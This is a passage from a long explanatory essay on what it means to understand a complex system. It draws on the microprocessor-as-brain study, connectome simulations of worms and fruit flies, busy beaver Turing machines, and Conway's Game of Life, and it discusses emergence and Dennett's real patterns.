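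Several of the methods found something true, but none revealed how the chip was organised to add numbers. They could show that certain transistors were active while the chip added 27 and 15, but not that the voltages stood for binary digits, that a carry passed from column to column, or that the chip was following an instruction to add. Without these facts, nobody could use the results to work out 27 + 17.

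*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* is good evidence that a designer's description can provide more understanding than a complete physical one. The transistor-level simulation can reproduce everything the chip does, but a person can use it only by running it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the study, proposes that reverse engineering should produce a summary that is both faithful and economical. The simulation is faithful but not economical, while the designer's description is both. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's emphasis on compactness.

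However, engineers had their account before the chip existed, and did not get it by analysing data from a finished one. Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. We can't learn from this case how to find such an account when nobody knows what to search for, or whether every system has one.

### Why engineers can take one level at a time

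The engineer's account works because each level of the chip depends on only a few facts about the level below. A gate treats one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0, and its output is clearly high or low, so small differences between transistors don't build up from gate to gate. The designer of an adder needs to know which output a gate gives for each input, but not how the gate was made. A programmer needs to know the instruction set, but not the design of the adder.

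The games are evidence of this independence. The simulation ran them even though it modeled transistors as on-off switches, which leaves out most of their physics. Hobbyists also play the games on emulators, programs that carry out the 6502's instructions without representing any transistors.

A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, calls this "abstraction segregation". Engineers design each layer to hide its internal workings from the others and to connect with them only through a stable interface. They do this largely so that they can replace one layer without redesigning the rest, but it also makes the whole system much easier to understand. This separation is perhaps the best argument for Ierusalem and Senin's claim that nothing unexpected arises between the levels of code.

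The higher level is independent of the lower one only as long as the lower one works properly. A NAND gate with a stuck transistor no longer works as a NAND gate, and the instruction set doesn't determine what a program will do on a chip with that fault. The removal experiment therefore broke the guarantee that normally lets people ignore the transistors.

The 6502's design is independent of the programs it runs, so a person who understands the chip still needs the program to find out how the gorilla in Donkey Kong behaves. The designers finished the chip years before anyone wrote the game, so they could understand the processor completely without knowing anything about the game.

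### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and evolved rather than being designed. He also said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections.

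The brain's variability and spare circuits are a weak defence of the methods, since both should make a brain harder to analyse than a chip. Jonas and Kording make a similar argument, accepting that people should be careful about generalising from processors to brains but seeing little reason to expect the methods to work better on the harder system.

Sejnowski's remark about software is a more serious problem for "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" The Donkey Kong program was stored in separate memory, not in the 6502, and the chip used the same circuits for every game. We should therefore not expect to find a transistor specialised for Donkey Kong, however good our methods are. In a brain or a trained network, what the system has learned is in its connections, so some of its parts could well be specialised for one task, and a method that gave misleading results on the chip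 might correctly identify them.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that brains and trained networks both improve through many small adjustments to the whole system, which ties their parts more closely to the outside world than the parts of a processor. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to a particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and can erase specific memories in animals. Researchers using similar methods on artificial networks have also found parts that they can interpret and manipulate. The paper offers its explanation for these successes as a guess, and acknowledges that none of them fully explains the mechanism. The successful interventions are better evidence than finding responsive cells, because Jonas and Kording's brightness "detectors" show how easily a striking response can mislead.

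### Testing the methods on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing neuroscience's methods on trained networks, which may be a better test if a chip is too unlike a brain. Researchers can observe and change every unit in a network, as they could with the 6502, but a network also resembles a brain in that many simple units work in parallel and learning determines their connections.

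Nobody knows a trained network's algorithm in advance, and Lindsay considers this an advantage. Researchers who know the right answer may steer their analysis towards it, as they could when matching patterns of activity to 25 known signals. She suggests using each method to form a hypothesis about the network and then testing that hypothesis by experiment. In her example, a network reads handwritten digits in noisy images, and a method separates the activity related to the digit from the activity related to the noise. If the method has separated them correctly, removing the noise-related activity should make the network more accurate. Lindsay would grade each method on a scale from no interpretable result, to a vague intuition, to a clear idea for an experiment, to an experiment that confirms the idea.

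Some methods would be hard to test on artificial networks. Ordinary networks have nothing much like the brain's rhythms, for instance, so the chip remains useful for checking how people interpret such rhythms.

Lindsay also cites several earlier studies of artificial networks, which found that the tuning of single units mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists' interest in it would suggest. Strong tuning sometimes went along with worse performance. These findings are a problem for the view that the methods mislead only on chips, because the same kind of evidence was misleading for networks that had learned their task.

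Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the common neuroscience practice of comparing artificial networks with brain recordings and treating the network that best predicts the recordings as the best model. They replaced the brain with networks whose architectures they knew, and checked whether the usual scores would identify the correct architecture from six candidates. One common score measures how well a weighted sum of a candidate's activity predicts each unit in the target network. It identified the correct architecture for most layers, but for several layers in three of the target networks, a different architecture scored highest. In one case, the highest-scoring candidate had feedback connections and the target had none. Researchers have used such scores to argue that the visual system relies on feedback.

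A second score, which compares how similarly two networks represent a set of images, ranked the right architecture first each time, though some wrong ones came close. But when Han and colleagues compared 12 networks based on convolution (which applies the same small filter across an image) with 14 based on attention (which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly), neither score reliably distinguished the two families. The conditions were favourable, with no noise and usually 3,000 recorded units per layer. More natural images and more recorded units helped. Anyone with the training code could have read the architecture from it. Lillicrap and Kording were at least right that the code can reveal some facts that are hard to recover from a network's activity.

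*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) describes a more recent test on a simulated zebrafish larva that turns to follow moving stripes. The researchers had a language model write and revise programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the larva's brain, then compared the programs with the circuit that had produced the activity. The best program's average error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but the program did much worse with a combination of movements that the researchers had held back. It relied on a memory of past activity, whereas the simulated fish used its senses. The researchers could read all of its mathematically precise code, but they could not match its parts to the circuit.

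They then ran the search again with information about which units were connected, but not how strongly. The best program now performed much better on the new movements. It also recovered the connections' relative strengths and which ones excite or inhibit, and its error on these connections was more than 30 times smaller than before.

This result is compatible with those from the 6502, where a complete wiring diagram explained so little, because the two studies used the wiring differently. Lueckmann and colleagues used it to narrow a search for programs that also had to predict the activity, whereas Jonas and Kording analysed wiring and activity separately. Hints about how the circuit was organised and what its inputs meant also guided the search, as if someone had told Jonas and Kording to look for an adder. The simulated circuit may have been easier to recover than a real one because it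 was small and fully observable, and people had built it in layers with distinct functions. Lueckmann and colleagues hope to test the approach on a living zebrafish's brain, using recordings of its activity and a forthcoming map of its connections.

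## Worm and fly brains with known wiring

Since 1986, neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the whole nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Such a diagram, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses (the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another). Jonas and Kording could check their results against the engineers' account of the chip, but nobody designed the worm or wrote a program for it, so neuroscientists have only the animal to work from.

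### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

A wiring diagram shows only the routes a signal could take. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals actually travel. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a certain light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a laser at one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

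In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. This was more common when a synapse directly joined the two. However, the researchers established that in a large fraction of the directly wired pairs, stimulating one neuron had no real effect on the other.

Signals can also travel by indirect routes, so the team simulated the whole network to predict how each pair of neurons would respond based on the wiring. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and used gene expression data to estimate whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (R² was below 0, where 1 would be a perfect match).

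Some of the estimated strengths and signs were probably wrong. The neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it by releasing a different substance. Choosing the strengths and signs that best matched the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor. The diagram also leaves out some signals. Neurons can release small molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and affect neurons that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. In 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the responses fitted the wiring better, though still not well.

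The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. These three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

The engineered worms moved at most a fifth of normal speed, so their signals may differ from those of ordinary worms. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and other properties, and if these were wrong, the wiring would look less informative than it is. But neither problem easily explains the RID case, since the mutants carried the same engineered genes and the difference between the two groups doesn't depend on the simulation.

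### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024, researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), points out that such a map doesn't include how strong each synapse's signal is, how learning changes that strength, or what happens when a chemical such as octopamine floods the system.

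Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far one can get without this information. They simulated 127,400 neurons that all follow the same rule:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20
dg/dt = −g / 5

Here *v* is a neuron's voltage in millivolts, *g* is the input it is receiving, and time is in milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to −52. If it reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. Each time a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 to a neighbour's *g* for every synapse between them, or subtracts 0.275 if the firing neuron is inhibitory. The input fades so fast that it raises the voltage by at most 16% of its initial size. A resting neuron therefore fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or in quick succession through fewer. The researchers took the other constants from earlier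 studies and adjusted only the 0.275.

Activating the simulated neurons that sense sugar also activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons, whose activation scientists had thought attractive to flies, would inhibit feeding except when the sugar was very strong. Experiments with live flies confirmed both the inhibition and the exception.

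Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were correct. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. In 106 of the tests, the team activated a certain type of cell to see whether the fly would extend its proboscis. Only 14 types had this effect, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right 95% of the time, identifying 10 of the 14 types and wrongly predicting the effect for one other. On the remaining tests, about 84% of its predictions were correct.

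Some of the errors have plausible explanations. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron at rest has no effect. In a real fly, a cell called Phantom may trigger feeding by inhibiting another cell that normally suppresses feeding. The model also failed on a cell that seems to rely on neuropeptides, much as the worm's wiring diagram failed on RID.

### Wiring plus a task

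Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled in the missing numbers differently. Their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers for 64 types. They set these by training the model to estimate motion in film clips, as one would train an ordinary artificial network, without using any recordings of neural activity.

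They trained 50 such models and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting darker. Taken together, the models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. They also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cell families as motion detectors.

The models needed both the wiring and the task to predict neural activity well. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers accurately predicted cells' preferences for light or dark, but not which cells respond to motion in which direction. Models trained on the task but given only the average wiring between cell types predicted neural activity poorly. The task belongs to Marr's top level because it specifies what the circuit computes, so the researchers had used a higher-level description to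 make up for missing physical data.

The trained models also contained a mechanism that people can describe briefly. A T4 cell receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and slower inhibition from a point beside it. If an edge moves in the cell's preferred direction, it reaches the excitatory point first, and the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. If the edge moves the other way, the inhibition starts first and largely cancels the excitation. Experiments had already found this arrangement in flies, so the researchers could tell that the models were right.

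### When the wiring isn't enough

The 50 models had the same wiring and had learned the same task, but they didn't all work the same way. In some, the T4c cells preferred upward motion, as they do in flies. In others they preferred downward motion, and in a third group they had no preference. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the group that matched flies did best, by a small margin. In the models where T4c preferred downward motion, two types of cell that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Researchers who knew only that T4c prefers upward motion could discard these models, and would then correctly predict the preferences of the other two types as well.

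Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied whether a network's wiring is enough to predict its activity. They used one network, the "teacher", to stand in for a brain, and trained a "student" with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties to reproduce its activity. They found that the wiring often doesn't determine the activity, even for networks that perform a specific task. But recording a few of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity about the rest, and their theory can help researchers choose which ones to record.

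How well wiring predicts activity also depends on how densely a network is connected. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and task. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the correlation between the real and reconstructed activity was 0.85. With 80%, it was 0.38, because there were many more unknown connection strengths to guess. Adding noisy estimates of those strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. The result for sparse networks is encouraging because real brains are sparsely wired.

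Networks with different wiring can also learn the same task. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) partly rewired the fly motion network without changing the number of connections into and out of each neuron, and found that it initially learned about as well as the original. The evidence is weak because he trained the networks for only five or ten steps, rewired at most about a third of their connections, and measured only how well they did the task, not whether their neurons behaved like a fly's.

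### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and feeds. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body and described the result as an uploaded fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had published the brain model but not the new part, which was the connection to the body.

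That connection is crucial because the map covered only the brain, and nobody could trace the neurons that drive the legs. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Eon instead linked brain signals to movement patterns in the body model. This makes it hard to tell from the video how much of the walking comes from the fly's wiring. The article also reports that the system reproduced behaviour with 91% accuracy, but this seems to be the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study, which had no simulated body.

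A newer map includes the nerve cord that carries signals between the brain and the body. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts the map's size at about 166,700 neurons. Programmers soon had virtual flies playing Doom and Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demos whose source code he could find and concluded that most did not run the whole loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly's programmer had trained it so heavily on one track that it couldn't play others. In other projects, programmers had added a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome itself, so the fly's original wiring may have contributed little. Mineault thinks getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop is still a research problem.

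### Missing data or a missing level?

Suppose a team solved that problem, and its virtual fly did everything a real one does. Gao and Ganguli (2015) proposed a similar thought experiment in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*. They imagined that neuroscientists could measure, in an animal behaving normally, all the connections in a circuit, the activity of all its neurons, and how the connections change with learning. They then asked how neuroscientists would get from these data to an understanding of the circuit.

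Gao and Ganguli pointed out that researchers already know every connection in an artificial network, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and every training example, and can do almost any experiment on it. Yet in 2015 Gao and Ganguli thought that a meaningful understanding of these networks "still eludes us", and that researchers had not even agreed on how to recognise one.

Gao and Ganguli suggested a standard from the physicist Richard Feynman that is close to de Regt's. By this standard, people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For example, an engineer knows, without simulating the oil, that doubling the width of a pipe lets 16 times as much slow-flowing oil through at the same pressure. Simulating a brain in full detail would therefore not amount to understanding it. Gao and Ganguli hoped instead for a series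 of simpler models that would show which biological details matter for a given behaviour.

Missing data and a missing level of description are therefore different problems. Missing data are likely to make a simulation's predictions wrong, and better measurements may correct them. But people who lack a level of description can't explain how the circuit works, even if the simulation is right every time.

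The worm's wiring diagram lacks data that researchers have begun to supply. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of which neurons can signal to each other by neuropeptides, based on anatomy, gene expression and experiments on which molecules bind to which receptors. Randi and colleagues' measurements supply more of the missing data, and they predicted the activity of unstimulated worms better than the models based on wiring did. But these measurements are a table of thousands of responses, and someone could memorise it and still not know what the worm's neurons are computing.

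For parts of the fly, researchers have made progress on both problems. Shiu and colleagues studied two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, which connect to a neuron involved in grooming by 103 and 78 synapses respectively. Their simulation predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate the grooming neuron, although one might expect both groups to activate it based on the synapse counts. An experiment confirmed the prediction. In the model, they found a likely reason: JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. When they switched these three off in the simulation, JO-F could activate the grooming neuron. Nobody had yet tried this in a living fly, but the explanation fits in a sentence and lets a person predict the result of an intervention without running the model.

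There may be many explanations of this size to find. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that the fly brain's dynamics are best described in terms of small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another. But this analysis starts from the wiring, so experiments still have to test whether stimulating one group has little effect on the others.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used wiring, without recordings of the cells' activity, to predict that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it see shapes by detecting the orientation of lines and edges. It surely helped that vision scientists already knew what an orientation detector was and what kind of wiring could produce one. Jonas and Kording had made the same point about adders.

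Collecting more data is not always the best way to reach such a description. In many experiments, a few patterns account for most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli suspect that this is often because the tasks are simple. A monkey that only reaches in one of eight directions can't produce many patterns of activity, however many neurons researchers record. Their theory implies that the number of neurons researchers need to record grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity, so squaring the complexity would roughly double the number of neurons needed. This helps researchers with limited equipment, but a compact description from a simple experiment may reflect the task more than the brain.

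### The brain's "code" in development and learning

If a higher-level description is hard to find in the finished brain, it may be better to study how the brain came about, as Lillicrap and Kording suggested. The fly's visual system provides some support for this. It repeats much the same circuit in hundreds of columns, which is why Lappalainen and colleagues could describe 1.5 million connections in terms of 64 cell types. The rules for growing such a circuit could be far shorter than a list of its connections.

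In a fly, most of these rules would concern development. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar and that their function comes mainly from their wiring, whereas learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. Researchers studying a mammal would therefore also need to know about its experience, the equivalent of the training data that Lindsay found missing from Lillicrap and Kording's 100 lines.

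Studying development could also provide some of the missing data, since the genes active in a neuron affect which chemicals it releases and responds to. But a biologist could know all the rules by which a T4 cell grows and still have to work out how the finished cell detects motion.

Gao and Ganguli's example is a more direct challenge, because it includes the learning rule and the full training history, and they still didn't think anyone understood the networks. They mention some general results about learning that meet Feynman's standard, such as how a network's weights come to reflect statistical patterns in its inputs. These results help explain how networks learn, but not how a particular network recognises a face.

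The 50 fly models shared their wiring, objective and learning procedure, so knowing these was not enough to tell whether a given model's T4c cells would prefer upward motion, downward motion or neither. The objective was somewhat informative, because models that did better on the task tended to have more realistic motion detectors (correlation 0.60). In real flies, T4c cells consistently prefer upward motion, so development must be more reliable than this training procedure. Biologists who discovered the rules of development might learn why the cells turn out this way, but to explain how a T4c cell tells up from down, they would still have to describe the timing of its excitation and inhibition.

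## Very short programs whose behaviour is hard to foresee

Neuroscientists who study the worm and the fly can blame some of their failures on missing data, but missing data can't explain a failure to understand a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Its program may be a table of only ten entries, all of its memory can be inspected, and it does the same thing every time. Ierusalem and Senin claimed that code in general has no emergence between its levels. If that is true of any code, it should be true of code this short.

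### A table of ten entries

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A head reads one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a few states. For each state and symbol, a table specifies what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. An entry may be blank, and the machine halts if it reaches one.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with a given number of states can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape of 0s. Machines that never halt don't count. This is the busy beaver problem, and for one, two, three and four states the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states, the answer is 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the table of the machine that runs this long:

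| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, state A |

Nobody designed this machine to do anything in particular. In 1983 the University of Dortmund held a two-day competition to find long-running five-state machines, and Uwe Schult won with one that halts after 134,467 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the current champion in 1989.

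Proving that no halting five-state machine runs longer took another 35 years. There are 21 ways to fill in each of the ten entries, which makes about 16.7 trillion tables. Many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses, and 181,385,789 remain once these duplicates are removed. A computer can run the machines that halt to the end, but someone had to prove that the others run forever.

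In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration to do this, and most participants had no academic post. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt. Most deciders look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one and no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. If such a set exists, the machine never halts, and nobody needs to follow what it does. In the spring of 2024 a contributor known as mxdys turned this work into a complete proof, adding many new ideas, and checked it with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

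Thirteen machines were beyond all the deciders and needed individual proofs. One of them runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop. Another has a table of only ten entries, but the proof that it never halts takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

### What the champion does

Few people could read the champion's table and guess that it halts at all, let alone when. But one can work out a higher-level description from the ten entries. Suppose the machine is in state A, the head is on a 0, and the only 1s on the tape are a row of *n* immediately to the right of the head. At the start, *n* is 0.

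The head writes a 1, runs to the right end of the row and adds three more 1s, so that the row now contains *n* + 4. It then turns back. Moving left from the last 1 but one, it keeps one 1, erases the next two, keeps one, and so on, in states A, C and E. What happens at the left end of the row depends on the remainder when *n* is divided by 3:

- If *n* = 3*k*, the groups of three fit exactly, and the head leaves *k* + 1 gaps of two 0s behind it. It then crosses the row repeatedly, and each round trip fills one gap and adds two 1s at the left end. When the gaps are full, the row has 3*k* + 4 + 2(*k* + 1) = 5*k* + 6 ones.
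- If *n* = 3*k* + 1, there is a 1 left over, and an extra turn at the left end adds two more 1s before the filling begins. The row ends up with 5*k* + 9.
- If *n* = 3*k* + 2, the head runs off the end of the row in state E and finds a 0. That entry is blank, so the machine halts.

Each time the machine completes one of these rounds, it is back in state A on a 0 with a longer row to its right. From the starting value, the rule produces

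0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366, 12,284.

The last number is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine halts. A person can do this arithmetic by hand in a few minutes, while the jump from 7,366 to 12,284 alone takes the machine more than 30 million steps. By the standard that foresight should take less computation than running the program, someone who knows this rule understands the champion quite well. They can also explain what each state is for, which nobody could tell from the table alone.

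Ierusalem and Senin recommended looking for an intermediate level when the gap between two levels causes surprises. That works here, though it doesn't remove every surprise. Nothing in the arithmetic rule suggests that the sequence will stop at its fifteenth number rather than its third. If the remainders were random, only about one sequence in 290 would avoid the halting case fourteen times in a row, and the only known explanation for why this one does is the calculation itself.

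Starting from 1, the rule gives 9, 21 and 41 and then halts, but nobody has proved that it halts from every starting number. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a historical survey by Pascal Michel, shows that many record-holding machines follow similar rules. Michel compares them to the Collatz problem, in which one repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Nobody has proved that this always leads to 1. For almost all of the machines in the survey, determining which inputs make them halt depends on solving an open problem of the same type.

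### A machine whose fate nobody knows

A six-state machine can be hard to predict even without unusual inputs. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, contributors discovered a machine called Antihydra in June 2024. Its table has only twelve entries, and there is an exact arithmetical description of what it does on a tape of 0s, but nobody yet knows whether it halts.

Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine also keeps a counter, which starts at 0, goes up by 2 for every even number and down by 1 for every odd number. It halts if the counter would ever go below 0, which happens if more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared.

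This almost certainly never happens. If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the counter would rise by half a point per number on average. Let *p* be the probability that it ever drops one point below its current value. Either the next number is odd and it drops immediately, or the next number is even and it then has to drop three points, so

*p* = ½ + ½*p*³,

and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The chance of falling below 0 from a height of *h* is therefore 0.618 to the power *h* + 1. The counter has already climbed past a billion, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 5 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵.

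But the numbers aren't random like coin tosses, and nobody has a proof. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100% chance of halting to a machine that mathematicians have proved runs forever. In October 2026, *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues) still described Antihydra's halting as unknown. Antihydra was one of 1,094 six-state machines that the community had not settled by August.

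Dos Santos and colleagues built a system on Google's Gemini model to look for higher-level rules in such machines. It worked from runs of the machines rather than from their tables. It compressed the patterns on the tapes, proposed arithmetic rules behind them, and then proved those rules in Lean, another program that checks proofs. It found exact rules of the Collatz type for eleven previously undocumented machines. These rules reduce whether each machine halts to an open question about arithmetic. As with Antihydra, people have the complete code and an exact higher-level description but still can't foresee whether the machine will stop.

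The six-state record holder is the reverse case, because simulating it is useless and only a higher-level description gives any foresight. It halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of exponents (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could ever run the machine to the end, but people know that it halts because they found shorter ways to derive what it does.

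### Gliders in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life has an even shorter program. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. The entire rule is that, at every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with two or three living neighbours stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

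The best-known pattern in Life is the glider, which has five living cells. Applying the rule four times gives:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, for example, the cell at the top dies because it has only one living neighbour. The cell below the middle of the bottom row comes alive because it has three. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell down and one cell to the right. Since the rule is the same everywhere, the glider repeats this every four steps unless it runs into something. A person can therefore predict that after 4,000 steps it will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally.

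Nothing in the rule refers to gliders or movement. Even Conway, who devised the rule, wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever, and he offered a prize for settling the question. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, suggested that the conjecture could be refuted by finding a "gun" that keeps shooting out moving objects. Guns that shoot gliders turned out to exist.

### Weak emergence and its critics

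In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) uses Life to illustrate weak emergence, or behaviour that nobody can derive from a system's rules without simulating the system. His main example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, which grows irregularly, emits gliders and leaves debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

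His definition requires that no quicker way exist, so even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. He also accepts that such a derivation may be too long and too full of accidental detail for anyone to understand, and that it can hide a simpler, higher-level explanation.

One argument that Conway's Game of Life is full of weak emergence relies on Turing's proof that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Conway showed that patterns of gliders can work as logic gates and make up a universal computer, so no procedure can tell, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever stabilise.

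Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that this kind of argument proves much less than it seems to. It rules out a single procedure that works for every pattern, but several procedures might each work for a broad range of patterns. He also argues that prediction is a matter of degree, and that the lack of a computational shortcut rules out only perfect predictions. Bedau's own paper gives an example of a rougher prediction. He notes that most random patterns in Life soon produce a glider, so someone who has watched many of them can make a good bet that the next one will too.

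Tabatabaei Ghomi also shows that a computation that has to go step by step can still have a shortcut. Suppose one bacterium divides in every generation, and so do all its descendants. A program that adds one for each division needs over a million additions to count the bacteria after 20 generations, whereas a program that doubles the total each time needs only 20 doublings. Both programs go through every generation. The champion is similar, because the arithmetic rule also has to pass through all fifteen numbers but is millions of times faster than the table.

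Thorén and Gerlee raise another objection in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*. They worry that any useful generalisation about the large scale may itself be the sort of shortcut that Bedau's definition excludes, so that the concept would apply only to chaotic systems. The glider suggests that they have a point. Most people are struck by its steady movement when they see Life, but four steps and a little reasoning are enough to predict that movement indefinitely, so it isn't weakly emergent. The history of the R pentomino is weakly emergent if anything is, and there seems to be little to understand about it. Weak emergence may therefore describe what people can't foresee well, but it is a poor guide to where they will find a helpful higher-level description.

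### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks the reader to imagine sending someone a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

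He then imagines a huge Life pattern that works as a computer and plays chess against itself. The science writer William Poundstone had estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. The rule is known and every cell is visible, but Dennett thinks someone who had no idea what the pattern was would almost certainly learn nothing by looking at the cells. A person who guessed it was playing chess could work out a good move, translate it back into gliders, and predict what the pattern would do next without calculating trillions of cells. This prediction could be wrong, since the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine. Dennett thinks people often rightly accept some errors in exchange for a much easier calculation.

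In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse argues that how data scientists work with data complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of the details, and undermines the usual case for real patterns. In a later paper, summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse holds that compressibility alone is not sufficient.

A complete record of the busy beaver champion's run would fill 47 million lines, and its ten-entry table reproduces all of them exactly. By the test of efficient description, the table is a superb account of the pattern. The same is true of the rule of the Game of Life, together with five starting cells, as an account of everything the R pentomino does. Dennett acknowledges that short programs can produce data that look random, such as the output of the random-number generators in ordinary computers. But if the source code is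 already the most efficient description, efficiency can't explain why people still want another one.

Dennett has an answer in the chess example, where the higher-level description is valuable because it saves an enormous amount of calculation. That kind of efficiency is different from brevity, since a description can be short to write down but slow to use, as the champion's table is.

### What the theorems forbid

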